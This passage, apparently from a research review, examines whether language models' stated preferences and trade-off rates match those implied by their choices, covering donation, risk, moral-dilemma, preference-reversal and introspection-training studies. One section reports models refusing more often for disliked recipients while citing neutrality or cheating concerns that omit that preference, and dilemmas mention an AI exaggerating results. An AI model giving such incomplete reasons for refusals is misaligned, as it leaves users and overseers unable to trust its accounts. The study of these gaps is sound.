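The steering experiment also shows that the fitted costs summarize a model's past decisions and help predict how much it will gain from steering. Before looking at the steered decisions, one can calculate how much a model would gain by fully adopting the prescribed costs. These predicted gains correlated at 0.56 with the actual ones, so models whose fitted costs were further from the target tended to benefit more. Yamin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 using costs fitted to the steered decisions, but this is weaker evidence because those costs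 already contain information about the decisions whose outcome they predict.

The effect of correcting the models' probabilities was much less predictable. When the researchers supplied the true probability of illness, the gains they had predicted from better beliefs correlated at −0.26 with the actual gains. The prompt should have changed only the models' beliefs, but the models also acted as if deferral now carried a larger penalty. Accounting for this change raised the correlation to 0.75. The rate implied by a model's choices therefore depends on whether the prompt gives an explicit probability.

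### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Models do much better when they only have to say which of two things they prefer. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with five unnamed frontier models. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in all 2,556 pairings of 72 possible donation recipients. They calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, from the answers. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly.

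Rankings that the models stated all at once closely matched the order implied by hundreds of separate comparisons, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The researchers then asked the models, in new conversations, which of two recipients a user should donate to. The advice followed the models' preferences very closely, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. When the models had to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were still between 0.80 and 0.91.

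These figures look much better than those from the medical study, but they come from an easier test. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same forced choice, and both ask the model which recipient is better. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. A model that gives a food bank $90,000 and a museum $10,000 has the same ranking as one that gives them $51,000 and $49,000. Similarly, a model can know that a missed illness is worse than a false alarm and still be badly wrong about how much worse.

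The link also weakened when the models did tasks other than giving advice. Slama and colleagues had them answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who would donate any prize money to a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, but the difference was less than one percentage point. One model tended the opposite way, and the other two showed no clear relationship. On harder tasks involving web searches or computer security, preferences had no detectable effect, but that part of the study used only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small effect.

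One possible explanation is that training has taught models to be as helpful as they can, whoever benefits. Slama and colleagues also suggest that the preferences may be learned associations that shape what a model says about a recipient but have little influence on how hard it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' behaviour and preferences estimated from their choices, even though these preferences predicted 94% of new choices between outcomes in seven models. A mismatch between what a model says and how hard it works therefore doesn't prove that the model misreports its preferences, because its choices may not predict its effort either.

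Refusals offer another way to test self-report, because a model that refuses usually gives a reason. All five models refused to advise on donations more often when they liked the recipients less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. But one model attributed most of its refusals to a need to stay neutral, even though its refusal rate depended on the recipient. In the reading task, some models said that helping would be cheating, but their pattern of refusals suggested that their opinion of the recipient played a role. Each stated reason may be partly true, but it omits the preference that made a refusal more likely, which a user would need to know.

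### Attitudes to risk

Researchers can also compare models' self-reports about risk-taking with their behaviour, and most evidence suggests that the two don't match. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews earlier attempts and concludes that self-reports have failed most consistently at predicting risk-taking. For instance, giving a model a persona changed its self-reported self-control but not how it played a card game that measures risk-taking. Even questionnaires written for a specific task agreed only weakly with behaviour in the same session, and not at all when the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions.

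People show a similar pattern. In a large study cited in the same paper, people's answers to different questionnaires about risk were consistent with each other, but correlated only weakly with what they did in risk-taking tasks. Their behavior in different tasks was also only weakly correlated. This makes it hard to say that the questionnaires were wrong, because people may not have a single attitude to risk.

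Newer models may be easier to test. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment, which they varied, and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure payment at which a model is indifferent gives its exchange rate between safe and risky tokens. That payment was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, and the paper treats 9.49 as the result for a model that picks the option with the higher expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed their choices under most rewordings. Claude Opus 5 was more sensitive, and its indifference point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure payments all at once or one at a time.

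A model that follows such a simple rule should be able to state its rate easily. If someone asked GPT-5.6 how many sure tokens the gamble is worth, the textbook answer of 10 would be close to correct. The older models in the medical study may have found this harder, because their decisions didn't follow such a simple rule until they were given a probability. But a correct answer about the gamble would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who can calculate an expected value could give it.

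### Do stated rates agree with each other?

A model's stated values can also contradict each other, even before they are compared with its choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's tastes to six models and asked for dollar values in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the user would pay for a single flight, apartment or hotel room. In the other, they presented two priced offers and asked how much one price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

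A model's answers should be consistent with each other. If an item is worth $U(x)$ to the user and costs $p$, the offer is worth $U(x)-p$. Suppose a model states that the user would pay up to $500 for a direct flight and $350 for one with a stop. If both cost $300, the flight with a stop would have to be $150 cheaper for the user to be indifferent. If the model answers $60 when asked directly how much cheaper it would have to be, it has given two different prices for avoiding a stop, $150 and $60.

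Ford and colleagues found large and persistent inconsistencies of this kind, mainly between the two types of query. Because they averaged repeated answers, random variation can't explain the result. Their models were estimating someone else's preferences, and they compared the models' statements only with each other. Still, the inconsistencies are a problem for any test of stated rates. If a model's choices imply $100 for avoiding a stop, the stated rate is either 50% too high or 40% too low, depending on which question the experimenter asked.

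The same doubt applies to the medical study, because its prompts ask for the costs as "numeric values where higher means more costly" without explaining that doubling the number should mean doubling the cost. A model that answers "false positive 3, false negative 9" may be giving severity scores, in which case the ratio of 3 has no exact meaning. Asking how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness would make this misunderstanding less likely.

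### Stated and acted-on moral values

Tests of moral trade-offs are less direct. Abels and colleagues estimated models' preferences in a dedicated task and compared them with the same models' choices in three social dilemmas, games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the good of others. In the control condition, the models favoured their own payoff more strongly in the games, and showed less concern for other people and the environment, than the estimates suggested.

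The direction of this difference is worrying because a user who relied on the estimates would expect more generous behaviour than the models show. But it isn't clear that the models misreported anything, since a model that cares about others but plans badly can make choices that look selfish.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to comparing moral statements with moral choices. It uses each model's choices to estimate an ideal answer to each of five moral questions and a weight for each question's importance. The weights were fairly even across the five questions. Some models' answers to the survey without constraints were clearly inconsistent with the preferences estimated from their choices.

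According to the paper, its estimates have limited validity because the models' choices weren't consistent enough for any utility function to explain them fully. The comparison also covers only the models' answers to individual questions, not their trade-off weights. A model could report its opinion accurately on all five and still be unable to report how much of one value it would sacrifice for another.

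## How much of the gap comes from the way the questions are asked?

Choosing between two options and putting a number on them are different tasks, and psychologists have long documented that people often give conflicting answers to the two. If models have the same tendency, the trade-off rate a model reports can differ from the rate its choices imply, even when it has exact information about how it chooses.

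### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known conflict comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students picked one bet from each pair and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price they would accept for each bet.

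The students chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then asked a higher price for the riskier one. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices contradicted their choices, so indifference between the bets doesn't explain the result.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to account for the bet's other features. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The amount people could win on the riskier bet affected their prices but not their choices, while the amount they could lose on it affected their choices but not their prices.

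The reversal was weaker when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of a selling price. But it persisted in a third experiment, where 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, under rules that made an honest price the best strategy. The experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. After choosing the safer bet, they still asked a higher price for the riskier one 56% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same reversals among casino patrons in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

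A small example shows why self-knowledge doesn't prevent this. Suppose a woman compares a 90% chance of $100 with a 30% chance of $300, both worth $90 on average, and values each bet at

$$V=\text{prize}\times\text{chance}^{\,k}$$

If the chance of winning falls by 1% of its value, the prize has to rise by about $k$% to make up for it. Suppose a person's $k$ is 1.2 when choosing and 0.8 when naming a price.

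| Task | 90% chance of $100 | 30% chance of $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ($k$ = 1.2) | $88 | $71 |
| Pricing ($k$ = 0.8) | $92 | $115 |

She chooses the first bet but asks a higher price for the second. If she knew herself perfectly, she could predict all of these answers. But if a researcher asks for her exchange rate between chance and prize, she has to say 1.2 or 0.8, and whichever she gives will be off by a factor of 1.5 for the other task.

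### The same reversal in language models

In a preregistered experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 each chose between the gambles in 28 such pairs and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each gamble. The models put a higher price on the gamble they hadn't chosen 48.4% of the time at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% of the time at their highest. In about four out of five of these cases, they chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

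A model that chose and priced at random would contradict itself half the time, so the 48.4% is less informative than it looks. The experimenter therefore also calculated the minimum conflict possible given how often the model gave each answer. For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, at least 45% of its choices must conflict with its prices, however one pairs them. This minimum averaged 34.2% at the lowest reasoning settings and 27.1% at the highest. More reasoning lowered total conflict by 17.7 percentage points but the minimum by only 7.1, so it seems to have made the answers less random without reducing the underlying conflict much.

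The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so they can compare gambles in general. But they may not reverse their preferences for the same reason people do. These gambles closely resemble the ones in a famous experiment, and the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of it.

*Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, 1990) traces the reversal in people to the form of the answer. A price is in dollars, so payoffs in dollars count for more in pricing than in choosing. If this applies to value trade-offs, the unit of the answer should affect the stated rate. Asking how many dollars it is worth to warn one person about a data leak would draw attention to the money and produce a lower value per person than asking how many people a company must warn to justify spending $1,000.

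### When one good matters more than the other

When people think one good is clearly more important, the trade-off they express also depends on whether they choose between two options or match them. In matching, a researcher leaves one number blank and asks people to fill in the value that makes the options equally good. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) argues that people give the more important attribute more weight in choice than in matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect.

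In the leak example, a manager might say that warning three people for $900 is exactly as good as warning nobody for free, which implies a value of $300 per person. But if offered the same warning for $1,100, the manager may still pay, because protecting people seems more important than saving money. That choice implies a value of at least $367 per person.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the purpose of each task. In a choice task, people have to find a difference between the options, and the most important attribute is an obvious place to look. In a matching task, they are trying to make the options equal, so they have to consider both attributes.

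If models behave the same way, their choices should favour the more important good more strongly than their matching answers do. The medical models showed the opposite gap, since they stated a higher weight for missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, than their diagnoses implied. The prominence effect therefore probably doesn't explain that mismatch, assuming the models rank a missed illness as more important than a false alarm.

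### Importance depends on the range

In many surveys, respondents rate how important each attribute is instead of making trade-offs. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective needed to make up for a loss on another. An importance rating doesn't contain this information unless the respondent knows how much of each good is at stake. For example, price may matter most in choosing a hotel room when rooms cost $100 to $1,000, but hardly matter when they cost $100 to $105.

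In the leak example, a rate of $400 per person gave weights of 8 for people and 10 for money, because the questions ran up to 10 people and $5,000. If the experimenter lowers the maximum cost to $500, the weight on money should fall to 1. If the model still answers "people 8, money 10", each person still has a weight of 0.8, but each dollar now has a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.002. The answer then implies a rate of $40 per person, a tenth of the original, even though the model's values haven't changed.

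People don't adjust their importance weights enough when an attribute's range changes. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, direct importance ratings didn't respond to the range at all. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports some adjustment with two other methods, but on average only about a third of what the theory requires.

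Participants in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's (1978) *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* seemed to have their own plausible range in mind and to see no reason to change their weights when the experimenter changed the options. In that case, their ratings could be truthful, but a researcher who converts them with the wrong range will get the wrong exchange rate. A language model has read about many hotel prices and may likewise have typical prices in mind when it rates the importance of price.

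### Values in the abstract and in dilemmas

The range problem also affects one of the best-known comparisons of what models say with what they do. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and care, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles and ranked these values in two ways for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

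Chiu and colleagues got the stated ranking by asking 1,200 questions about pairs of values, such as "Which is more important to uphold?" They got the other ranking by having the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI is exaggerating how well an experimental medicine works, but terminally ill children will die without the medicine. If the model chooses to report the exaggeration, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. They then ranked the values by Elo ratings calculated from these wins.

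The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about it, but it came first in their choices. With only 16 values, a correlation has to be about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so these results are better described as no detectable relationship than as evidence that the models act against their stated values.

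Confusion about the words is unlikely to explain the gap, because adding definitions hardly changed the stated rankings. But a question about whether privacy or truthfulness matters more doesn't specify how much of either is at stake, while a dilemma usually does. If most of the privacy violations in the dilemmas are serious and most of the lies are minor, a model could generally give more weight to truthfulness and still choose privacy most of the time.

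A value can also rank highly without influencing the model's choice, because an action often has several values behind it and choosing that action counts in favour of all of them. Chiu and colleagues built the dilemmas around risky behaviour such as deception and power-seeking. If privacy tends to be on the side of the cautious action, a model that only avoids risky behaviour will seem to rank privacy first.

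Chiu and colleagues consider a model's choices a more reliable measure than its stated answers because the choices produced more consistent rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's rankings scored 0.76 across five kinds of dilemma and only 0.55 across five wordings of the stated question. But some of the wordings are different questions, such as which value the model favours "in practice" and which "should take precedence". A model that recognises the difference between how it chooses and how it should choose could correctly give different answers to these two questions.

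### Letting models say "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* repeats the comparison with 24 models and changes which answers they can give. When models had to pick one value in the abstract questions and one action in the dilemmas, the correlation between the rankings varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The researchers then let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to the abstract questions and ranked the values using only the remaining answers. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and most other models' correlations also rose. Because the dilemma choices hadn't changed, the improvement must come from changes in the stated ranking. When a question offers no other option, a model with no general preference between two values still has to pick one, and that arbitrary answer counts as much as a firm preference.

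This is the clearest evidence that the form of the question produces part of the gap in models. Letting models decline the abstract questions also changes how the gap relates to capability. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the more capable ones tended to report trade-offs that matched their choices more closely when they could decline, with a correlation of 0.58. There was no such pattern when they had to answer.

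However, the higher correlations apply only to part of what the models were asked to rank. Every model declined at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some declined nearly all. A model may describe its strongest priorities well but be unable to predict how it would settle the other conflicts.

When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some declined almost every time, which left few choices to build a ranking from. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the stated priorities were correct. "Depends" may be the most accurate answer for a model that trades values off differently in different situations.

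Even without a neutral option, repeated forced choices can reveal weak preferences, because a nearly indifferent model will often split its answers. But *Mind the Gap* uses settings that make a model's answers as repeatable as possible, so a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one.

### Giving a model its own ranking

*Mind the Gap* tests whether models fail to act on their stated values because the dilemmas don't prompt them to consider those values. It puts each model's own value ranking in its instructions before the model chooses. Agreement between ranking and choices improved modestly for a few models, such as Gemma 3 4B, but got worse for many others, including all the Claude models.

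The number of values may be part of the problem. *Mind the Gap* cites earlier work in which the same technique improved the match by about 23% with three values, but by only about 4% with six. A ranking also leaves out information needed to make trade-offs. If privacy is third and truthfulness fifth, the ranking doesn't settle whether a model should tell a serious lie to prevent a trivial breach of privacy. A model could follow its ranking sensibly and still depart from it when much more is at stake for the lower-ranked value.

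The models failed even with the list in their context, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the gap. The failure doesn't show that they ignore their own values, though.

### General principles and specific cases

*Alignment Revisited* tests whether models keep to general principles in specific cases. It has 23 general questions, each with several concrete variants. The researchers asked each general question in ten wordings and recorded how often the model endorsed a principle, then how often it followed that principle in the concrete variants. These two shares differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

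Part of the gap comes from comparing questions about different things. One general question is whether people prioritise looks over money when they choose a partner. In the concrete version, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 and has to choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the woman with the higher income. Lydia Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, criticises this role-play. She also objects to counting a model's choice as gender bias when it has to pick "he" or "she" for an engineer or a nurse.

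Other variants change the stakes. The general question asks whether it's acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one case, a self-driving car can save five pedestrians by hitting one person, and in another by hitting two. Suppose a model endorses the principle, swerves in the first case and refuses in the second. These answers are consistent, because the principle doesn't cover sacrificing two people. They show that the model requires between 2.5 and 5 lives saved for each life lost. But the measure counts it as following the principle in only half the cases and records a difference of 0.5, which is above the average for either model.

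Some of the differences are too large for this explanation. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's difference was 1, meaning it always gave one kind of answer when asked in general terms and never gave it in the concrete cases. A complete reversal deserves attention, but it could still come from a poorly matched pair of questions. So we can't tell from the averages alone how often models break principles they hold.

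### Measuring what the respondent meant

Even when the questions are well matched, the researcher and the respondent may understand an attribute differently. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* shows how much this can affect people's results. Its 1,396 participants said how important seven qualities were to them in an AI's responses, such as being factual or creative, and then rated 29,347 responses from 1 to 100.

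People's priorities matched their ratings better when the researchers measured each quality from other participants' impressions of the AI model than when they measured it from the text. The average effect was 0.85 rating points for the impressions and 0.00 for the textual measures, such as counting numbers and capitalised words to capture factual and informative writing.

The larger effect is small on a 100-point scale, and models that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others. But general approval can't explain all of the effect, because it disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the perceived score for a different quality.

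Length affected ratings more than any other feature of the text, but the survey never mentioned it. A typical increase in length raised a response's rating by about 5.6 points. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave it less weight. A question about length might therefore have revealed more than the seven questions about general qualities did.

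The dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues used have a similar weak point, because another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labeled the values behind each action. Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and mostly agreed that the values supported the actions, with an average score of 4.25 out of 5. Their ratings make the labels plausible but don't show that the tested model identified the same values in the dilemma, or that it chose the action because of them.

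### What a fair comparison keeps the same

An experimenter has to describe the same goods, in the same amounts and for the same decision-maker, when the model makes choices and when it reports its trade-offs. The experimenter also has to allow equal reasoning in both tasks and ask what the model would do, rather than what someone should do.

Some variation will remain even then. Reusens and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone made their estimates of what models would pay for hotel features vary more. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking assistants trade off price, quality and brand, varied its questions for six models by presenting the options as data records instead of prose, listing the price first, describing the client or letting the models reason before answering. These changes affected how decisively the models chose and the dollar values their choices implied, but not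 the direction of their preferences. A model's claim that it prefers better rooms may therefore hold across formats, even if its claim that a better room is worth an extra $60 holds for only one.

An experimenter can estimate how much the form of the question contributes to the gap by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model's choices in the leak example imply $400 per person. The experimenter then asks, for the same company and leak, what cost would make warning three people exactly as good as warning nobody, and the model answers $1,800. That is $600 per person, so naming a cost instead of choosing raises the rate by a factor of 1.5. When the experimenter asks what companies in general should spend to warn one person, the model answers $1,000. The more general question raises the rate by another factor of about 1.7, for a total gap of a factor of 2.5.

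Neither question was about the model's own choices, so the answers don't show that it is wrong about them. To test that, the experimenter needs to ask at what cost the model would stop choosing to warn three people. An answer of $1,200 would correctly report the rate its choices imply, even though the model gave two other rates earlier, while an answer of $3,000 would misreport its behaviour.

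## Can a model report trade-offs it learned only from examples of choices?

Even if the model in the leak example correctly reports that it would stop paying at $1,200, the same common sense could have produced both its choices and that report.

Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training models to make randomly chosen trade-offs that common sense can't predict. They taught the trade-offs only through examples of choices, then asked the models to report them as numbers.

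### Teaching a model random preferences

The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. The models chose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. In a typical prompt, the model has to imagine that it is Jason Bourne, the fictional spy, choosing between two central vacuum systems that differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration.

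Plunkett and colleagues gave each character five random weights from −100 to 100, where a negative weight means the character wants less of something. Bourne, for example, might prefer noisy vacuum systems with short hoses. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 altogether. Each example lists two options and gives the letter of the one the character's weights favour, but the training data never includes the weights.

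Suppose that across all the questions suction power varies by 500 watts and hose reach by 20 feet. If Bourne's weights are 50 for suction and 60 for reach, each watt is worth 0.1 points and each foot is worth 3, so he would give up 30 watts for one more foot of hose. Suppose also that system B has 329 more watts than system A but 14 fewer feet. If we ignore the other three attributes, B gains about 33 points for suction and loses 42 for reach, so Bourne picks A. The model is given only the letter he picks, and has to infer his weights from 50 such choices.

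After training, the researchers had the models make new choices and fitted weights to those choices with a logistic model like the one in the leak example. The fitted weights differed somewhat from the ones the researchers had tried to teach. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that the models kept some of their common-sense expectations, for example that most people would prefer a larger condo.

They asked for the reports in separate conversations, each about a new pair of options, on a scale from −100 to 100.

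### What the models could report

The table shows the correlation between the reported and fitted weights in the three experiments.

| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from models without the training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on choices (Experiment 1) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on correct reports for other characters (Experiment 2) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
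| The model's own guesses about new characters, before training on reports (Experiment 3) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports (Experiment 3) | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the first experiment, the information in the trained models' reports must have come from whatever the fine-tuning changed inside them. Common sense can't explain the result, because the models without the training had the same knowledge of Jason Bourne and vacuum systems, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because none of those choices were in the conversation. This is a case of privileged access, since another model that read the same prompt wouldn't have the information.

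GPT-4o could put a trade-off into numbers, at least roughly, after seeing only choices. The medical study, in which models stated costs that didn't fit their diagnoses, therefore doesn't show that language models must see a trade-off in words before they can put it into numbers.

In the second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the characters, which they call "introspection training", and tested them on the other 50. Since the weights of different characters were unrelated, the models couldn't learn the test characters' weights from these examples. They must have become better at reporting preferences they had already learned.

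Most of what people want to know about a model did not come from fine-tuning, so a skill that works only for fine-tuned preferences would be of limited use. The third experiment therefore added 100 new characters with new kinds of decisions, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not been fine-tuned on these characters and had to rely on their own ideas about what each would like. Each model made 100 choices for each new character, and the researchers fitted weights to those choices. They then compared the model's reports with these weights before and after training it on correct reports for all 100 original characters.

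The improvement was about as large as in the second experiment. Plunkett and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned a more general ability, or at least a tendency, to report accurately how they make trade-offs.

### Did the models just learn to use the scale?

The third experiment is harder to interpret than the first because its weights weren't random. A model can use common sense to guess that Valjean prefers cheap cereal, then choose cheap cereal for him and report a negative weight on price, without any access to how it makes choices. This might produce correlations close to the 0.46 and 0.40 found before the training.

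The rise to about 0.7 could also have a mundane explanation, which is that the examples taught the model how to use the reporting scale. The reporting prompt asks "how heavily" the model weighted each attribute but doesn't explain what a negative number means. Suppose the model's choices for some character imply weights of 70 for suction, −60 for noise, 30 for dirt capacity, 40 for reach and 50 for filtration. If it reports 60 for noise, meaning that noise matters a lot, and gets the other four exactly right, the correlation falls from 1 to about −0.06. Examples of correct reports would show the model that a minus sign means less is better. If it had been scoring nearly everything between 60 and 90, they would also show it that weights spread over the whole scale.

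This would be a useful improvement in the reports, but it wouldn't mean that the model had gained any more information about its choices. The same doubt applies to the second experiment, and less strongly to the first, where the models got no examples of reports.

Researchers studying people ran into the same difficulty. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants first reported how much they had cared about each attribute and then, in separate questions, whether they wanted more or less of it. Participants in the first study found the second set of questions confusing, so the researchers reworded it. The average correlation was 0.80 with the old wording and 0.86 with the new, although the two studies also used different sets of choices.

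A simple test would show how much of the models' improvement comes from learning to use the scale. An experimenter could explain in the prompt that a negative number means "less is better", or ask for direction and importance separately, and then measure how much the training still improves the reports. The experimenter could also train a second model on reports in the same format but with the weights shuffled between attributes. That would teach it the range of the numbers without teaching it to be accurate, but it might also teach it to report at random.

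### From correlations to exchange rates

Even a correlation of 0.75 doesn't by itself establish that the models could report exchange rates, because a report made up only of plus and minus signs could reach it. Such a report would reach 0.54 if 81% of the signs were right and about 0.75 if 93% were right, assuming that the fitted weights are spread evenly over the scale, as the random ones were, and that wrong signs are equally likely for large and small weights. The models did give graded numbers, so they may have known more than the signs.

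If the weights are evenly spread, someone who guessed zero for every weight would have a typical error of 58 points. Estimating the weights from GPT-4o's reports would reduce that error to about 49 points after the first experiment and about 39 after the training on reports, provided the user corrected for any general tendency of the reports to be too high or too low.

An error of 39 points is large compared with the weights. Suppose the reports put Bourne's weights at 50 for suction and 60 for hose reach, which gives the rate of 30 watts per foot. If both weights are off by 39 points, the true rate could be about 6 watts per foot (suction 89, reach 21) or 225 (suction 11, reach 99). Some of the error comes from the fitted weights, which 100 choices can't determine exactly, so the reports are probably somewhat more accurate than this. But someone who wants to know how much of one thing the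 model will give up for another needs much more accuracy than the word "correlated" suggests.

Asking for weights also brings back the problem of ranges. The fitted weight for hose reach describes the effect of going from the shortest hose in the questions to the longest, but the reporting prompt includes only one pair of hoses. For the original characters, the model could have learned the range from the training examples, but for the new characters it had to guess. A report might be wrong because the model assumed a range of 10 to 100 feet, even if it knew precisely how many watts it would trade for a foot. Asking for that number of watts directly would avoid the problem.

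### How accurate are people?

Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people is about 0.80, which would put the trained models close to human accuracy. That figure comes from Morris and colleagues, but of their three studies in which people reported on their own choices, the second found a correlation of 0.86 and the third only 0.57. More importantly, the tasks differ a great deal.

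Participants in the first two studies made 100 choices between rental homes. Participants in the third chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. All of them then reported how they had decided. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), people chose one of three homes 14 times and then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Other participants chose jobs, colleges, dates or songs.

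| | Models | People, 100 choices | People, 14 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences | a character's | their own | their own |
| Attributes | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Basis for the report | a new pair of options, without the earlier choices | the choices they just made | the choices they just made |
| How the correlation is calculated | over all characters and attributes together | within each person, then averaged | for one attribute at a time, across people |
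| Correlation | 0.50 to 0.54, or 0.74 to 0.75 after training on reports | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.39 to 0.54 |

About half of the participants in the home-rental studies relied on a single attribute. They only had to name that attribute to get a correlation of 1, and most could. The models' characters were unlikely to be that simple, since all five weights were random. Leaving out the single-attribute participants lowers the human averages only a little, to between 0.52 and 0.82.

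How the correlation is calculated makes a bigger difference. Morris and colleagues also pooled the weights of all participants, which is closer to what Plunkett and colleagues did with their characters. This gave regression coefficients of 0.52 to 0.74, or only 0.43 to 0.58 without the people who used a single attribute. Regression coefficients aren't quite the same as correlations, but these are the closest human equivalent. In the first experiment, GPT-4o was already about as accurate as people by that measure, and it was more accurate after the training on reports. The people had no such training, though, so it would be unfair to conclude that models know themselves better.

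People's absolute errors also need careful interpretation, because they can be small even when a report misses the attribute that decides every choice. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's reported weights were off by 0.12 to 0.21 on average. Someone who uses only one of nine attributes has eight weights of zero. If that person reported zero for all nine, the average error would be just 0.11.

The lower figures from Cash and Oppenheimer don't necessarily mean that their participants knew less. In simulations like the ones from their school study, even perfect self-knowledge gave correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65, because 14 choices are too few to estimate six weights precisely. The real participants in the same four domains reached 0.48 to 0.51. The difference was statistically significant only for homes, although two other measures of accuracy showed a clear gap in every domain.

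In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, participants returned after a day or two and repeated the task with new homes. The weights they stated in the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.76, while the weights fitted to their choices correlated at only 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the lower correlation to people applying their preferences inconsistently. The weights people stated in the first session predicted 82% of their choices in the second, and the weights fitted to their first-session choices predicted 84%. Within a session the gap was about 10 percentage points, so most of the fitted weights' apparent advantage disappeared when they were used to predict choices they hadn't been fitted to.

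For a long time, psychologists thought people were much worse at reporting their own trade-offs. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found that people couldn't accurately report what had influenced their decisions, such as which pair of socks to take. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation in the home-rental studies, the mean answer was 0.44, and only three people said 0.80. Senior faculty predicted 0.32. According to Morris and colleagues, much of the research from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people because researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, when many use shortcuts, and because they studied small groups of undergraduates.

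Some newer evidence is unfavourable. In their study of school choice, Cash and Oppenheimer conclude that parents know too little about what drives their decisions and are likely to look for the wrong information. Accuracy also ranges from nearly perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured predicted how accurate people were, including how much insight they believed they had.

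The same researchers tested whether accurate people were merely observing their own behaviour by showing each participant's choices to a stranger and paying the stranger for guessing the weights correctly. The participants were still more accurate than the strangers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't learn from the choices alone.

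Most human studies measure preferences that people already have, so participants can always answer from what they believe about themselves, such as that they hate small kitchens. John and Edwards proposed a method much closer to the one used with models. They taught people a set of weights through examples and feedback, then compared people's estimates of the weights with the true ones. They wanted to find out which ways of asking for weights work best, which is still an open question for language models.

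### What are the reports about?

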